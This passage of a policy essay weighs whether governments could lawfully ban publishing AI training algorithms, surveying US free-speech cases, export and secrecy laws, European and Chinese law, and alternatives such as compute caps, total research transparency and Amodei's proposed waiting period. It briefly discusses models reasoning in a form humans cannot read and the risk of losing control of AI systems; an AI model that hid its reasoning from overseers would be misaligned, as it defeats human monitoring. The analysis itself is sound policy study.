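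Chips could also be restricted to running only approved models. Scher compares this to the software that stops people from copying films, which has a poor record. Somebody would also have to show that an approved model could not do AI research, but there is currently no reliable way to find the upper limit of what a model can do.

It would be simpler never to build such systems. Scher's example is a rule that would limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training text and cap the model's score on tests of AI research ability. This would have been easier a few years ago. Leading companies say that their systems already do part of their research, and a rule about new models would not remove existing ones. Governments could still try to keep the weights of the most capable models from spreading, but Scher doubts that companies could protect them from a well-resourced state. If a company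 released such weights publicly, nobody could recall them.

When Scher and colleagues published their treaty in November 2025, they believed it would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately. They warned that it would no longer be enough once an AI could automate much of AI development, because governments would then have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones.

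## Free speech and freedom of research

No court has ruled on a ban on publishing AI algorithms, because no legislature has passed one. American courts would probably be the hardest to persuade, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and judges generally treat scientific writing as speech. An international agreement would not remove this obstacle. Four Supreme Court justices wrote in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override the Constitution, and American courts have accepted this since. A law implementing the MIRI treaty would therefore face the same First Amendment challenge as any other ban.

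*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the study closest to the question, concludes that using a classification scheme to keep AI research from being published would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Scher reached this conclusion despite having good reason to want such a law to survive, since he also co-wrote the MIRI treaty.

### Stopping a paper and punishing its author

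A prior restraint stops speech before it reaches anyone, through either a court order or a rule that people must get permission first. The government can also wait until the speech appears and then prosecute the speaker. The First Amendment limits both, but courts are much more suspicious of prior restraint because it silences people before anyone can see whether their words do harm.

In the leading case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Nixon administration had not justified its request to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The short, unsigned ruling gives no detailed test, and all nine justices wrote separate opinions. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. Mark and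 Scher treat this standard as the Court's test, but only Justice Byron White joined Stewart's opinion.

White also wrote that he could uphold criminal convictions on facts that would not justify stopping publication. A government that lost its case for an injunction might therefore still be able to prosecute the author.

The case most like a ban on AI papers is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland said his information was already public. The editors sent the Department of Energy a copy to check the technical details, and the department replied that much of the article was secret under the Atomic Energy Act, regardless of who had written it. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, an order blocking publication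 until the case was decided.

Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner by letting it avoid approaches that fail, though he did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement. Proponents of a ban could say much the same of an AI paper that saves its readers many failed experiments. Warren also relied on a "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe cherished rights, while wrongly ruling against the government might help to bring about a nuclear war, which no later court could put right. Yudkowsky and Soares could make nearly the same argument for a ban.

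However, nobody in Warren's court doubted that hydrogen bombs worked, since the United States had first exploded one some 26 years earlier. The physicist Hans Bethe also testified that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the article. In an AI case, experts would disagree about whether superintelligence was possible and whether the paper in question brought it closer. Warren also had a statute that specifically prohibited disclosing such information, and he saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

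The decision carries little legal weight because it came from a single trial judge before a full trial. Other newspapers published the information while an appeal was pending, so the government dropped the case and the magazine ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

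### What code says and what it does

Courts also ask whether a law targets what people say. Mark and Scher give the example of a law against showing cannabis in public service announcements, which is content-based because it singles out a topic. A law against televising any public service announcement after 10 p.m. is content-neutral. A content-based law normally has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and less precise tailoring.

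Computer code is a difficult case because people read it and machines run it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued when the government required a licence to export his encryption program, Snuffle, which he wanted to post online. A federal appeals panel sided with him in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the export rules worked as a licensing scheme for scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate safeguards. She compared cryptographers' use of source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to mathematicians' use of equations, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*.

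This opinion stood for less than five months, though people still cite it as the law. In September the appeals court voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never happened, because the government loosened its rules first. According to Brausch's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016), the case went back to the trial judge, who ruled for the government in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. Even before its withdrawal, the opinion covered only encryption source code as cryptographers use it.

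Judge Boyce Martin's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a safer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption code on his course website. Officials had told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy containing the restricted code. Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code, and compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He added that courts should consider what the code can do when deciding how far the government may regulate it. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them.

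Martin did not say whether the export rules passed this test. They had just changed, so he sent the case back to the trial court. His ruling binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

The government's side did better in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. A federal appeals court in New York agreed that the program was speech, but it upheld an order barring Corley from posting it or knowingly linking to it. The judges reasoned that the copyright law behind the order was content-neutral because it targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than the information its code conveyed to readers. They also stressed that the program took effect with little human action.

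Suppose a researcher posts a paper about a faster way to train models, along with the code. Under the reasoning in *Corley*, Congress might be able to restrict the code because of what it makes a computer do. Even this is uncertain, because DeCSS unlocked a DVD almost immediately, while a training program needs chips, data and time before it produces anything dangerous. Restricting the paper would be much harder. It is dangerous only because people can understand it and use the idea, so a law against it is a law against what it says. If Congress banned only the code, a competent engineer could rewrite it from the paper.

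Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, but not model weights. People write, teach and discuss algorithms, whereas weights are meant to instruct a machine, and nobody discusses trillions of them one by one. They compare this to the plans for a skyscraper, which communicate ideas between architects and engineers, although a city may still regulate the lift shafts and foundations. If they are right, a ban on releasing weights would be easier to defend than a ban on papers. But their view is a prediction, because the Supreme Court has never decided how far software counts as speech.

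The government could base a different argument on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American nonprofit wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress could make this a crime, even though the training consisted of speech. The majority accepted the government's judgement that such help could free the group's resources for violence, and did not require it to show that any particular lesson would lead to an attack.

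Mark and Scher find the ruling encouraging because it suggests that preventing a future and somewhat speculative harm can be a compelling interest. But it covered only help that people gave in coordination with a listed foreign group or under its direction. People could still write whatever they liked about the group independently. Someone who trained the staff of an illegal AI project would be in much the same position as the nonprofit, unlike someone who posted a paper publicly.

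### Laws that already restrict technical information

The United States already has several laws against sharing certain technical information:

| Law | What it restricts | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Disclosing secret nuclear data, including data that a private person worked out | Life |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Disclosing an invention after a secrecy order on its patent application | 2 years |
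| Export Administration Regulations | Sending listed technology or software to foreigners without a licence | 20 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Teaching people to make bombs, for use in a violent crime | 20 years |
| Economic Espionage Act | Stealing trade secrets | 15 years |

None of these laws would normally stop a researcher from posting a better way to train AI. The born-secret rule in the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear matters. A life sentence under the act requires intent to injure the United States or help a foreign country, while someone who only had reason to believe that the disclosure would have either effect faces up to ten years in prison.

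Prosecutions for leaking such data are very rare. One reason, according to Mark and Scher, is that a trial may force the government to reveal or confirm the secrets it wants to protect. A trial over an AI algorithm would have the same problem, because prosecutors could not convince a jury that a method was dangerous without explaining why it worked.

The Invention Secrecy Act covers people who apply for a patent, and they can claim compensation if a secrecy order costs them money. Researchers who don't apply can ignore it. This makes the act easier to defend in court but almost useless for stopping the publication of AI algorithms, since most authors post their methods without trying to patent them.

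The export rules have an even larger gap. They generally exempt technology and software published without restrictions, as well as most fundamental research intended for publication. Emailing a controlled method to a colleague in Beijing may therefore be a crime, even though posting it on a public website is legal. A January 2025 rule on AI exports kept this distinction. It would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but not weights that anyone could download. In May, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule.

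The exemption does not cover files that can go straight into a machine to make gun parts, which remain controlled even after someone has posted them online. This follows the logic of *Corley*, since a machine can use the file with hardly any help from a reader. A paper on training methods, by contrast, depends almost entirely on a reader to put it into practice.

The bomb-making statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to teach people how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that a particular student plans to use it for one. Publishing a chemistry textbook is therefore legal. In 2003 Sherman Austin, a young anarchist, received a year in prison for bomb-making instructions on his website. He had pleaded guilty, so his case did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

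AI companies use trade-secret law to protect unpublished algorithms. In 2024 prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and datacentres. But the law cannot make companies keep their algorithms secret. The owner of a trade secret is free to publish it, and other people can legally discover the same thing for themselves.

### A licence before publication

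The strictest version of the ban would require researchers to send each paper to a regulator and wait for permission. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts expect of licensing systems: clear standards, prompt decisions, review by a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Fletcher similarly wrote that a licensing system could hold speech back only for a brief, specified period. Congress could write all of these requirements into a law.

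Even with these safeguards, the government would have to justify suppressing the contents of accurate scientific papers, because the First Amendment protects them. The Supreme Court developed several of the safeguards in a 1965 film censorship case, in which a licensing board was looking for obscene films, which the First Amendment does not protect.

If the courts applied Stewart's test, the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A method that cuts the cost of training by 20 percent could contribute to a catastrophe only after other people had adopted it, combined it with further discoveries, obtained enough chips, evaded the inspectors and lost control of what they had built, so the damage would hardly be direct or immediate. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated that AI could cause such destruction,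 and that no clear precedent allowed a prior restraint because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

The government's best reply would be Warren's argument that some mistakes leave nobody to correct them. It might also have more evidence by then, since a Congress willing to pass this law would presumably have seen something that frightened it. Judges also often defer to the other branches on national security. Together, these points could be enough to justify blocking a single paper that most experts recognised as a major shortcut to superintelligence, but it is hard to see how they could justify delaying tens of thousands of ordinary papers every year while officials looked for that one.

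Vagueness is another constitutional problem, because a criminal law is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if officials can apply it however they like. Judge Warren decided that the Atomic Energy Act was clear enough, and most physicists would know whether they were describing the design of a nuclear weapon. The MIRI draft's ban on research that materially advances toward superintelligence has no such recognisable boundary, although Scher and colleagues call their restrictions "narrowly targeted".

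A list of forbidden topics would be clearer, but a court applying strict scrutiny would probably find it far too broad. The list would also have to keep up with the field. Mark and Scher think that no existing agency has the power to restrict AI research, and that Congress would have to grant it explicitly. The agency's new rules would then normally go through up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. This could take up to eight months, not counting drafting. In the 2024 study of language models that MIRI relies on, the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months.

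Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from these delays, and emergency rules and rules on military matters can already skip public comment. This would solve the speed problem, but researchers could then break the law by publishing a method that was legal to publish a week earlier, which would strengthen their argument that the law was vague.

### A crime of publishing with intent

Congress could instead let everyone publish, then prosecute only authors who intended to advance superintelligence. This would avoid the presumption against prior restraint. The intent requirement would also make the law somewhat less vague, because people usually know what they are trying to do.

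The law would still be content-based, though, and a bad intention does not by itself remove First Amendment protection. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), people may even advocate breaking the law unless they mean to bring about imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A paper whose author hopes for superintelligence in ten years would not come close to that standard.

The law would have a much better chance if building superintelligence were already a crime. The bomb-making statute works because it is tied to the violent crime that the speaker wants to assist. If a law like Sanders and Casar's were in force, Congress could forbid people to give technical help to a project that they knew was violating it. Courts generally let the government punish people who help to commit a crime, even if they help only with words.

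Courts would probably uphold this narrow version. It would also make the harm much easier to prove, because prosecutors would not have to persuade a jury that a particular algorithm might end the world. They would still have to show that the defendant knew about the illegal project and meant to assist it. "Help with a project that you know is illegal" is also far clearer than "research that advances toward superintelligence".

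A broader version that covered anyone who published a method hoping to bring superintelligence closer would probably fail. It would also be easy to evade, because authors would quickly learn to claim a different aim, such as saving electricity.

### A condition on public funding

The government has much more freedom to restrict research that it funds. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let it fund family planning on the condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion. The government could therefore probably refuse to fund research into more efficient AI training, as it did in 2014 when it paused funding for certain experiments that could make flu and other viruses more dangerous. Researchers normally have no right to a government grant, so officials would not have to prove that the work was dangerous.

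The government cannot use its money to control everything a recipient says. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups fighting AIDS abroad to adopt a policy against prostitution, because the rule reached beyond the programme the government was funding. By the same reasoning, the government could not require a university that accepted a federal grant for medical AI to silence a professor who studied training algorithms with private money.

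Funding AI research on the condition that officials can review the papers would be legally riskier than refusing to fund it. In 1991 Stanford University went to court over a $1.5 million contract for artificial heart research because the contract required government approval to publish preliminary results. A federal judge ruled for Stanford and found the restriction too vague. An agency that reserved the right to block "dangerous" AI papers might lose for the same reason.

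Of the three versions, the funding condition is the most likely to survive in court, provided that the government only declines to fund certain work. A law making it a crime to knowingly help an illegal project is the next most likely, and a general licensing system is the least likely. The versions more likely to survive would generally stop fewer papers; a funding condition, for example, would hardly affect the AI companies.

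A ban on publishing may be harder to defend in court than a ban on research. The Supreme Court has never recognised a right to run experiments, and a limit on how people use their chips looks more like a regulation of conduct than of speech. Researchers would answer that they cannot contribute to science without experiments, and a court might take this seriously if the law's real aim were to keep them from having anything to publish. A law against building superintelligence would be the easiest for the government to defend.

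### Papers written by AI systems

Most recent writing on AI and free speech is about what chatbots tell their users, but it would become relevant to a publication ban if AI systems began to discover algorithms and write the papers themselves. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that the public has a right to receive information whatever its origin. On this view, the First Amendment would still apply to a ban that covered only papers written entirely by AI.

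Courts have not decided whether a language model's output is protected speech. According to Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech, and the case then settled. Lyons thinks much of this output is protected. Mark and Scher conclude more narrowly that the law will protect people who use a language model to express themselves, but probably not the model itself as a speaker. For most papers the difference would be small, because a person who chose to post an AI's discovery would also be speaking. A company that passed a method from one copy of its model to another would have a weaker claim to protection.

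AI companies are already using the First Amendment against regulation. Elon Musk's xAI sued over a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. The Institute for Law & AI reports that a judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Companies would surely challenge a law that threatened their researchers with prison.

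### Europe and China

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that "scientific research shall be free of constraint" and that governments must respect academic freedom. In 2020 the EU's highest court relied partly on this article when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had driven the Central European University out of Budapest.

Under Article 52 of the Charter, governments may restrict this freedom by law if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. European judges would therefore weigh the danger of an algorithm against the damage to science, without the strong American presumption against prior restraint. They would probably still ask why a narrower law would not be enough. The Charter binds member states only when they carry out EU law, so a purely national ban might fall outside it.

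Article 5 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, goes further. It lets ordinary laws restrict free expression, but it makes no such exception for research and teaching. The legislature may limit research only to protect something else in the constitution, such as human life. Germany does imprison people for some research, including harmful experiments on human embryos. In 2010 its Constitutional Court also upheld strict rules on genetic engineering and said that lawmakers could take precautions before scientists had settled the long-term risks. A ban on dangerous AI research might survive on the same reasoning, even without the kind of proof that Stewart wanted.

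Requiring a licence to publish would be harder to defend in Germany. Article 5 also forbids censorship, and German courts understand this as an absolute ban on requiring official approval before publication. Germany might therefore accept a criminal law against certain experiments more readily than a board that reviewed papers in advance.

China's constitution also mentions freedom of speech and freedom of scientific research. But Article 51 forbids citizens to use their freedoms to harm the interests of the state or society. Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating the constitution, so a researcher there could not challenge a publication ban the way Bernstein and Junger challenged the American export rules.

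The Chinese government also has many of the necessary powers already. Its law on state secrets covers science and technology, and in 2020 the government added personalised recommendation algorithms to the technologies that companies need permission to export. That year, two Chinese universities posted notices on their websites saying that papers on the origin of the coronavirus needed central government approval before submission to a journal. Vague rules would make such a system easier to run, since nobody could get them overturned for being vague.

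China could stop companies such as DeepSeek from publishing, but it has so far let them publish a great deal. Still, the difference between the American and Chinese legal systems could make a treaty unstable. If both countries promised to ban publication and an American court struck down the American law, researchers in China could go on reading American papers while their own stayed secret.

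## The costs of a ban and the alternatives to it

The argument's last premise is that the harm a ban would prevent outweighs its downsides. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the downsides lightly, as some "mad scientists" losing their jobs. Scher and colleagues, however, acknowledge that under their treaty the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, companies and financial markets would lose money, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They still think racing to superintelligence would be worse.

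Most of these costs come from not building better AI. A ban on publishing has other costs, and several would be highest if companies could keep building better AI.

### Medicine and science

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a halt partly because of AI's "great benefits", according to Common Dreams (2026). If better AI would help cure diseases, people who might have been saved will die during any delay. Scher and colleagues answer that everyone could keep using existing models and specialised work could continue. They hope the limits on research would do "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", though the limits might have to be fairly broad within the field.

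This seems optimistic for a publication ban, because other sciences borrow from AI papers. DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, and so does RoseTTAFold, a rival that biologists at the University of Washington released in 2021. If a ban had forced Google to keep the transformer secret, DeepMind might still have used it, since Google owns DeepMind, but the biologists would probably have had to do without it.

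Whether a ban would save more lives than it lost depends on how much it delayed medical advances and how much it reduced the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If a ban held up advances that would have prevented 1 percent of these deaths, roughly 12 million more people would die over 20 years. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people on average, even without counting future generations. But if the advances would have prevented 10 percent of deaths, the delay would lead to 120 million deaths, and the ban would have to cut the risk by 1.5 points to save as many lives.

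The benefit of a publication ban is how much it lowers the risk, which may be much less than the total risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, and thinks limits on chips would remove most of it, should credit the ban only with the further reduction it would bring.

### Safety research

Safety research often produces new training methods that can also be commercially valuable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. Several of them hoped it would make AI safer. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful and polite, which is a large part of why people wanted to use it. A publication ban would have either kept the method from other safety researchers or exempted a paper that helped start the current AI boom.

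Secrecy already hampers people who check AI companies' work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recently questioned four leading companies about the risk of losing control of their systems. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR staff member writes that each question needed an obvious link to that risk, so METR could not just ask a company to describe its training in detail. The companies' lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. For months only a few people at METR could see and discuss everything, and when they could consult more of their peers, they heard many points they had not considered.

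Proponents can reply that if nobody builds more capable models, nobody has to check them. This is a good defense of the MIRI treaty, but not of a publication ban that lets companies keep building. Even for the treaty it is incomplete, because the halt is meant to last until alignment research succeeds, and secrecy would slow that research.

### Who would understand the systems

If companies could build but not publish, a few companies and governments would know how the most capable systems worked and everyone else would have to trust them. *AI 2040*, a plan the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026, is largely an attempt to avoid that. According to one of its supplements, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, officials who wanted to know whether a model was safe could consult only experts employed by the company they were regulating or by its rivals. The rivals would be glad to report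 a competitor's recklessness, but all the companies would be biased against industry-wide rules.

Secrecy could also hide abuse. A company, or a government pressuring one, might train a model to favour its own interests in a crisis without telling users. Outsiders could detect this much more easily if they could see every step of the training.

Scher and colleagues also worry about concentrated power. Without a halt, they expect a private company to build superintelligence. If the superintelligence obeyed anyone at all, control of it could rest with perhaps one to ten people. Their treaty would prevent this by preventing superintelligence. A ban on publication alone would not prevent it, and might leave control with even fewer people by making it harder for other companies to catch up.

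### Surveillance and censorship

Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, people could misuse the tools for enforcing a research ban to repress political opponents, conduct excessive surveillance and suppress legitimate research. Scher adds that well-meaning officials could also do harm by carrying out the restrictions badly. The tools range from a secure line for whistleblowers, which is hardly intrusive, to monitoring software on researchers' work computers, overseen by inspectors, and secure workplaces where researchers could not bring their own phones.

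In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, a page in their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies, and that treaties on nuclear arms did not lead to totalitarianism. They add that governments would have to obey the ban on superintelligence too. They argue that a ban would not be very invasive today, because building the most capable AI takes an extraordinary number of chips, but that it might have to be more invasive if serious AI development ever became possible on a laptop.

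This is a fairly good defence of inspecting large datacentres but a weaker one of policing research, because catching small groups would require monitoring people rather than chips.

Scher and colleagues argue that their treaty carries less authoritarian risk than the present course, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might have unrivalled power. They also note that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest several safeguards, including narrow legal powers and international control over how governments use them. But the comparison will persuade only people who expect superintelligence soon, because anyone who doubts that it is coming will see new powers of surveillance and censorship with no benefit to justify them.

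Openness, another of their suggested safeguards, is difficult to combine with a publication ban. A regulator who blocked a paper could not fully explain the decision without revealing the method, so the public could not tell whether the paper was dangerous or merely embarrassing to the government.

### Critics who reject bans

In a November 2026 article for Reason, Del Schlangen argues that Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would outlaw AI that people already use. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers by getting around restrictions. The sponsors said in September that today's models can do both. Schlangen also objects that people could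 go to prison for reckless violations, not just deliberate ones.

The sponsors could reply that they want to stop the companies now, and that a law covering only finished superintelligences would come too late. That may justify stopping further development, but a ban on possession might also apply to a student who had downloaded a capable model before the law existed.

Schlangen criticizes a ban on building and owning AI systems, but the same wording would work even worse in a publication ban. Almost any improvement in AI "could lead to" superintelligence if enough further improvements followed, so the law would cover most of the field.

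The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the reasoning behind both kinds of ban. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades because people adopt new tools slowly. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. If they are right, drastic measures to prevent superintelligence would make things much worse. They would rather reduce uncertainty about AI and make society better able to withstand accidents and attacks. A publication ban would directly hinder efforts to reduce uncertainty, because researchers do this by publishing what they find.

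Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience would be enough. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have an advantage at first, for example if AI systems can break into hospitals and power grids before anyone has used AI to secure them. These risks are a sensible reason to keep some AI systems away from the public, but not by themselves a reason to ban papers on training methods.

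Someone unsure which side is right might favour a ban because a legislature can repeal a mistaken law, whereas extinction is permanent. However, governments sometimes keep such powers after the original reason for them weakens. The born-secret rule for nuclear weapons is still in force after 80 years, although several countries worked out how to build hydrogen bombs long ago.

### Limiting chips or systems and leaving papers alone

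A cap on computing power would avoid most of the drawbacks specific to a publication ban. The AI Futures Project considers a version that forbids all AI research that needs large amounts of compute. Companies would declare their chips and let inspectors into their buildings, but would not have to give anyone access to their code. Safety researchers could still publish and discuss whatever they learned from existing models.

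But a cap would weaken as algorithms improved. Starting with a lower cap would delay this by a few years but would cost companies more.

A ban on building superintelligence would also allow papers to be published. Researchers could therefore legally keep publishing methods that made the ban easier to break, and a secret project could read them all. The more broadly such a ban defines what it prohibits, the more intrusive it tends to be, as Schlangen's argument shows.

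### Asking researchers to hold back

Researchers could also agree among themselves to withhold certain results. The best-known attempt in AI began in February 2019, when OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 but withheld the largest version of the model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news. That August, two researchers from Brown University released a copy they had trained themselves. OpenAI released the original in November, so withholding the weights while describing the method delayed public access to the model by nine months at most.

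A voluntary rule about algorithms would have to work the other way round. Researchers who found a way to cut compute by an unusually large factor, say ten, could send the paper to a small panel before posting it, as physicists did in 1940 and cryptographers in the 1980s. Scher suggests automated screening could speed up a compulsory review, and it could also speed up a voluntary one. Universities and conferences could start immediately, without a new law or police enforcement.

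Voluntary review by a panel would be the least intrusive alternative, and it might delay a few important papers. But researchers who disagreed with the panel could ignore it, and AI companies would still use their own discoveries. It would help most if the next big improvement came from a university whose researchers shared the panel's fears.

### Publishing nearly everything

The AI Futures Project wants the opposite of a publication ban. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". The group's plan would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a slowdown, with the United States and China verifying each other's compliance. Companies in several countries would keep training better models, but slowly, and rapid progress driven by automated AI research would be illegal, according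 to a summary in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

The group calls this total research transparency. Companies would do all their training and experiments in special datacentres that kept a record of the work. Anyone could request nearly anything in the record, including code, or pay to run experiments there on the newest models. No human, including the company's own researchers, could look at the weights directly. To make the weights harder to steal, the datacentres would send out only about a megabyte of data a second, and the public would get a copy of everything that left.

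At that speed, transferring a model with a trillion weights, stored as one byte each, would take about 12 days, in full public view. Transferring a few hundred lines of code would take a fraction of a second. The arrangement could protect weights reasonably well if other defences backed it up, but it is not meant to protect algorithms.

The group accepts that secret projects would benefit. It guesses, very roughly, that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. If researchers worked behind a security barrier but could go home, by its estimate 47 percent would still leak, because they would remember what they had learned. The figure would fall to 14 percent only if researchers had to stay on site and could send nothing out.

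If these percentages applied to five years of steady progress, a secret project would get about 3.4 years' worth under total transparency, 2.4 if researchers went home, and 0.7 if they could not leave. Keeping the work behind a barrier while letting researchers go home would thus deny the project about one year of progress in five. An ordinary publication ban would probably achieve less, since it would not put companies' researchers behind any barrier.

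The AI Futures Project thinks bad regulation is a bigger danger than secret projects, and expects openness to improve regulation. It also expects openness to weaken the race between companies. For example, a company might gain an advantage by letting its model reason in a form that humans cannot read, and may do so for fear that a rival will. That would be a safety risk, because today's leading models write out much of their reasoning in English, which lets people check it for signs of trouble. If every discovery became public at once, rivals could copy the advantage, so the company would have less reason to take the risk.

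This argument has some merit, but even a few weeks' lead can be profitable, and a company with more chips than its rivals could still benefit most from a shared method.

A more serious problem is that total transparency cannot be reversed. If someone discovered how to do a dangerous training run with a thousandth of the chips, everyone would know the same day. The group's main protection against leaks is to stop such algorithms from being developed. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says American and Chinese regulators would ban "egregiously dangerous" directions of research. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, had complained that an elite would decide which research was permissible. The group replies that the evidence behind each ban would be public. Its plan therefore combines a narrow research ban with compulsory publication of nearly everything else.

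The METR staff member likes the idea but calls it "a very tall order", because companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project expects leading companies and much of the American government to oppose the idea. The project also admits that if companies could not keep their results private, they might avoid safety research that could make them look bad.

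### A speed limit

Amodei wants to slow AI down without stopping it. In September 2026 he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and international efforts that would include authoritarian governments, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. On 30 November he followed this with an outline for American legislation. As Common Dreams describes it, companies would have to:

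- assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally;
- submit models to independent tests, with the government able to block unsafe ones;
- give outside evaluators "employee-like access";
- possibly wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors;
- meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

One alternative to a ban is a waiting period that slows AI development. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei likens it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep AI systems from improving one another faster and faster and give people time to study each one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

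A 90-day wait would matter most if AI research became very fast. It would lengthen a nine-month cycle for building each new model by a third, but if AI systems cut the cycle to one month, the wait would make it four times as long. The previous model could presumably keep working on its successor during the wait, so the real delay might be shorter.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the limit is too loose and progress could still accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval might only make dangerous work look safe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them in practice, because the one federal bill it has backed would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

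The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the regulator. He also thinks that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep newcomers out. These are reasonable worries about any powerful agency, and they apply even more to one that censors research, because it could block papers showing that its decisions were wrong.

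Amodei's outline calls for more openness, but mainly toward evaluators and the government. None of the five proposals would require or forbid companies to publish their algorithms. Unlike a publication ban, the speed limit would slow automated research inside a company whether or not anyone published the results.

| Measure | What it would stop | What it would leave open | How intrusive it would be |
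|---|---|---|---|
| Publication ban | Open sharing of new algorithms | Secret research and building | High for researchers, because officials control what they publish |
| Compute cap alone | Large training runs | Better algorithms and small or hidden clusters | Moderate, because inspectors must find and watch chips |
| Ban on building alone | Legal development of forbidden systems | Papers that help people break the law | Depends on how broadly the law defines those systems |
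| Voluntary review | Some papers whose authors agree to wait | Everyone else's papers and company research | Very low |
| *AI 2040* | Rapid automated progress and the most dangerous research | Slow progress, with most algorithms public | Very high for companies, which lose their secrets |
| Amodei's outline | Unsafe models and the fastest self-improvement | Continued progress, secret or published | Moderate, because evaluators work inside companies |

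A government could combine most of these measures. For example, it could cap computing power, impose Amodei's waiting period and ask universities to send in their most important discoveries. But it could not both ban publication and adopt *AI 2040*. The choice between them depends largely on whether it is more afraid of people misusing published algorithms or of companies and officials whose work nobody else can check.
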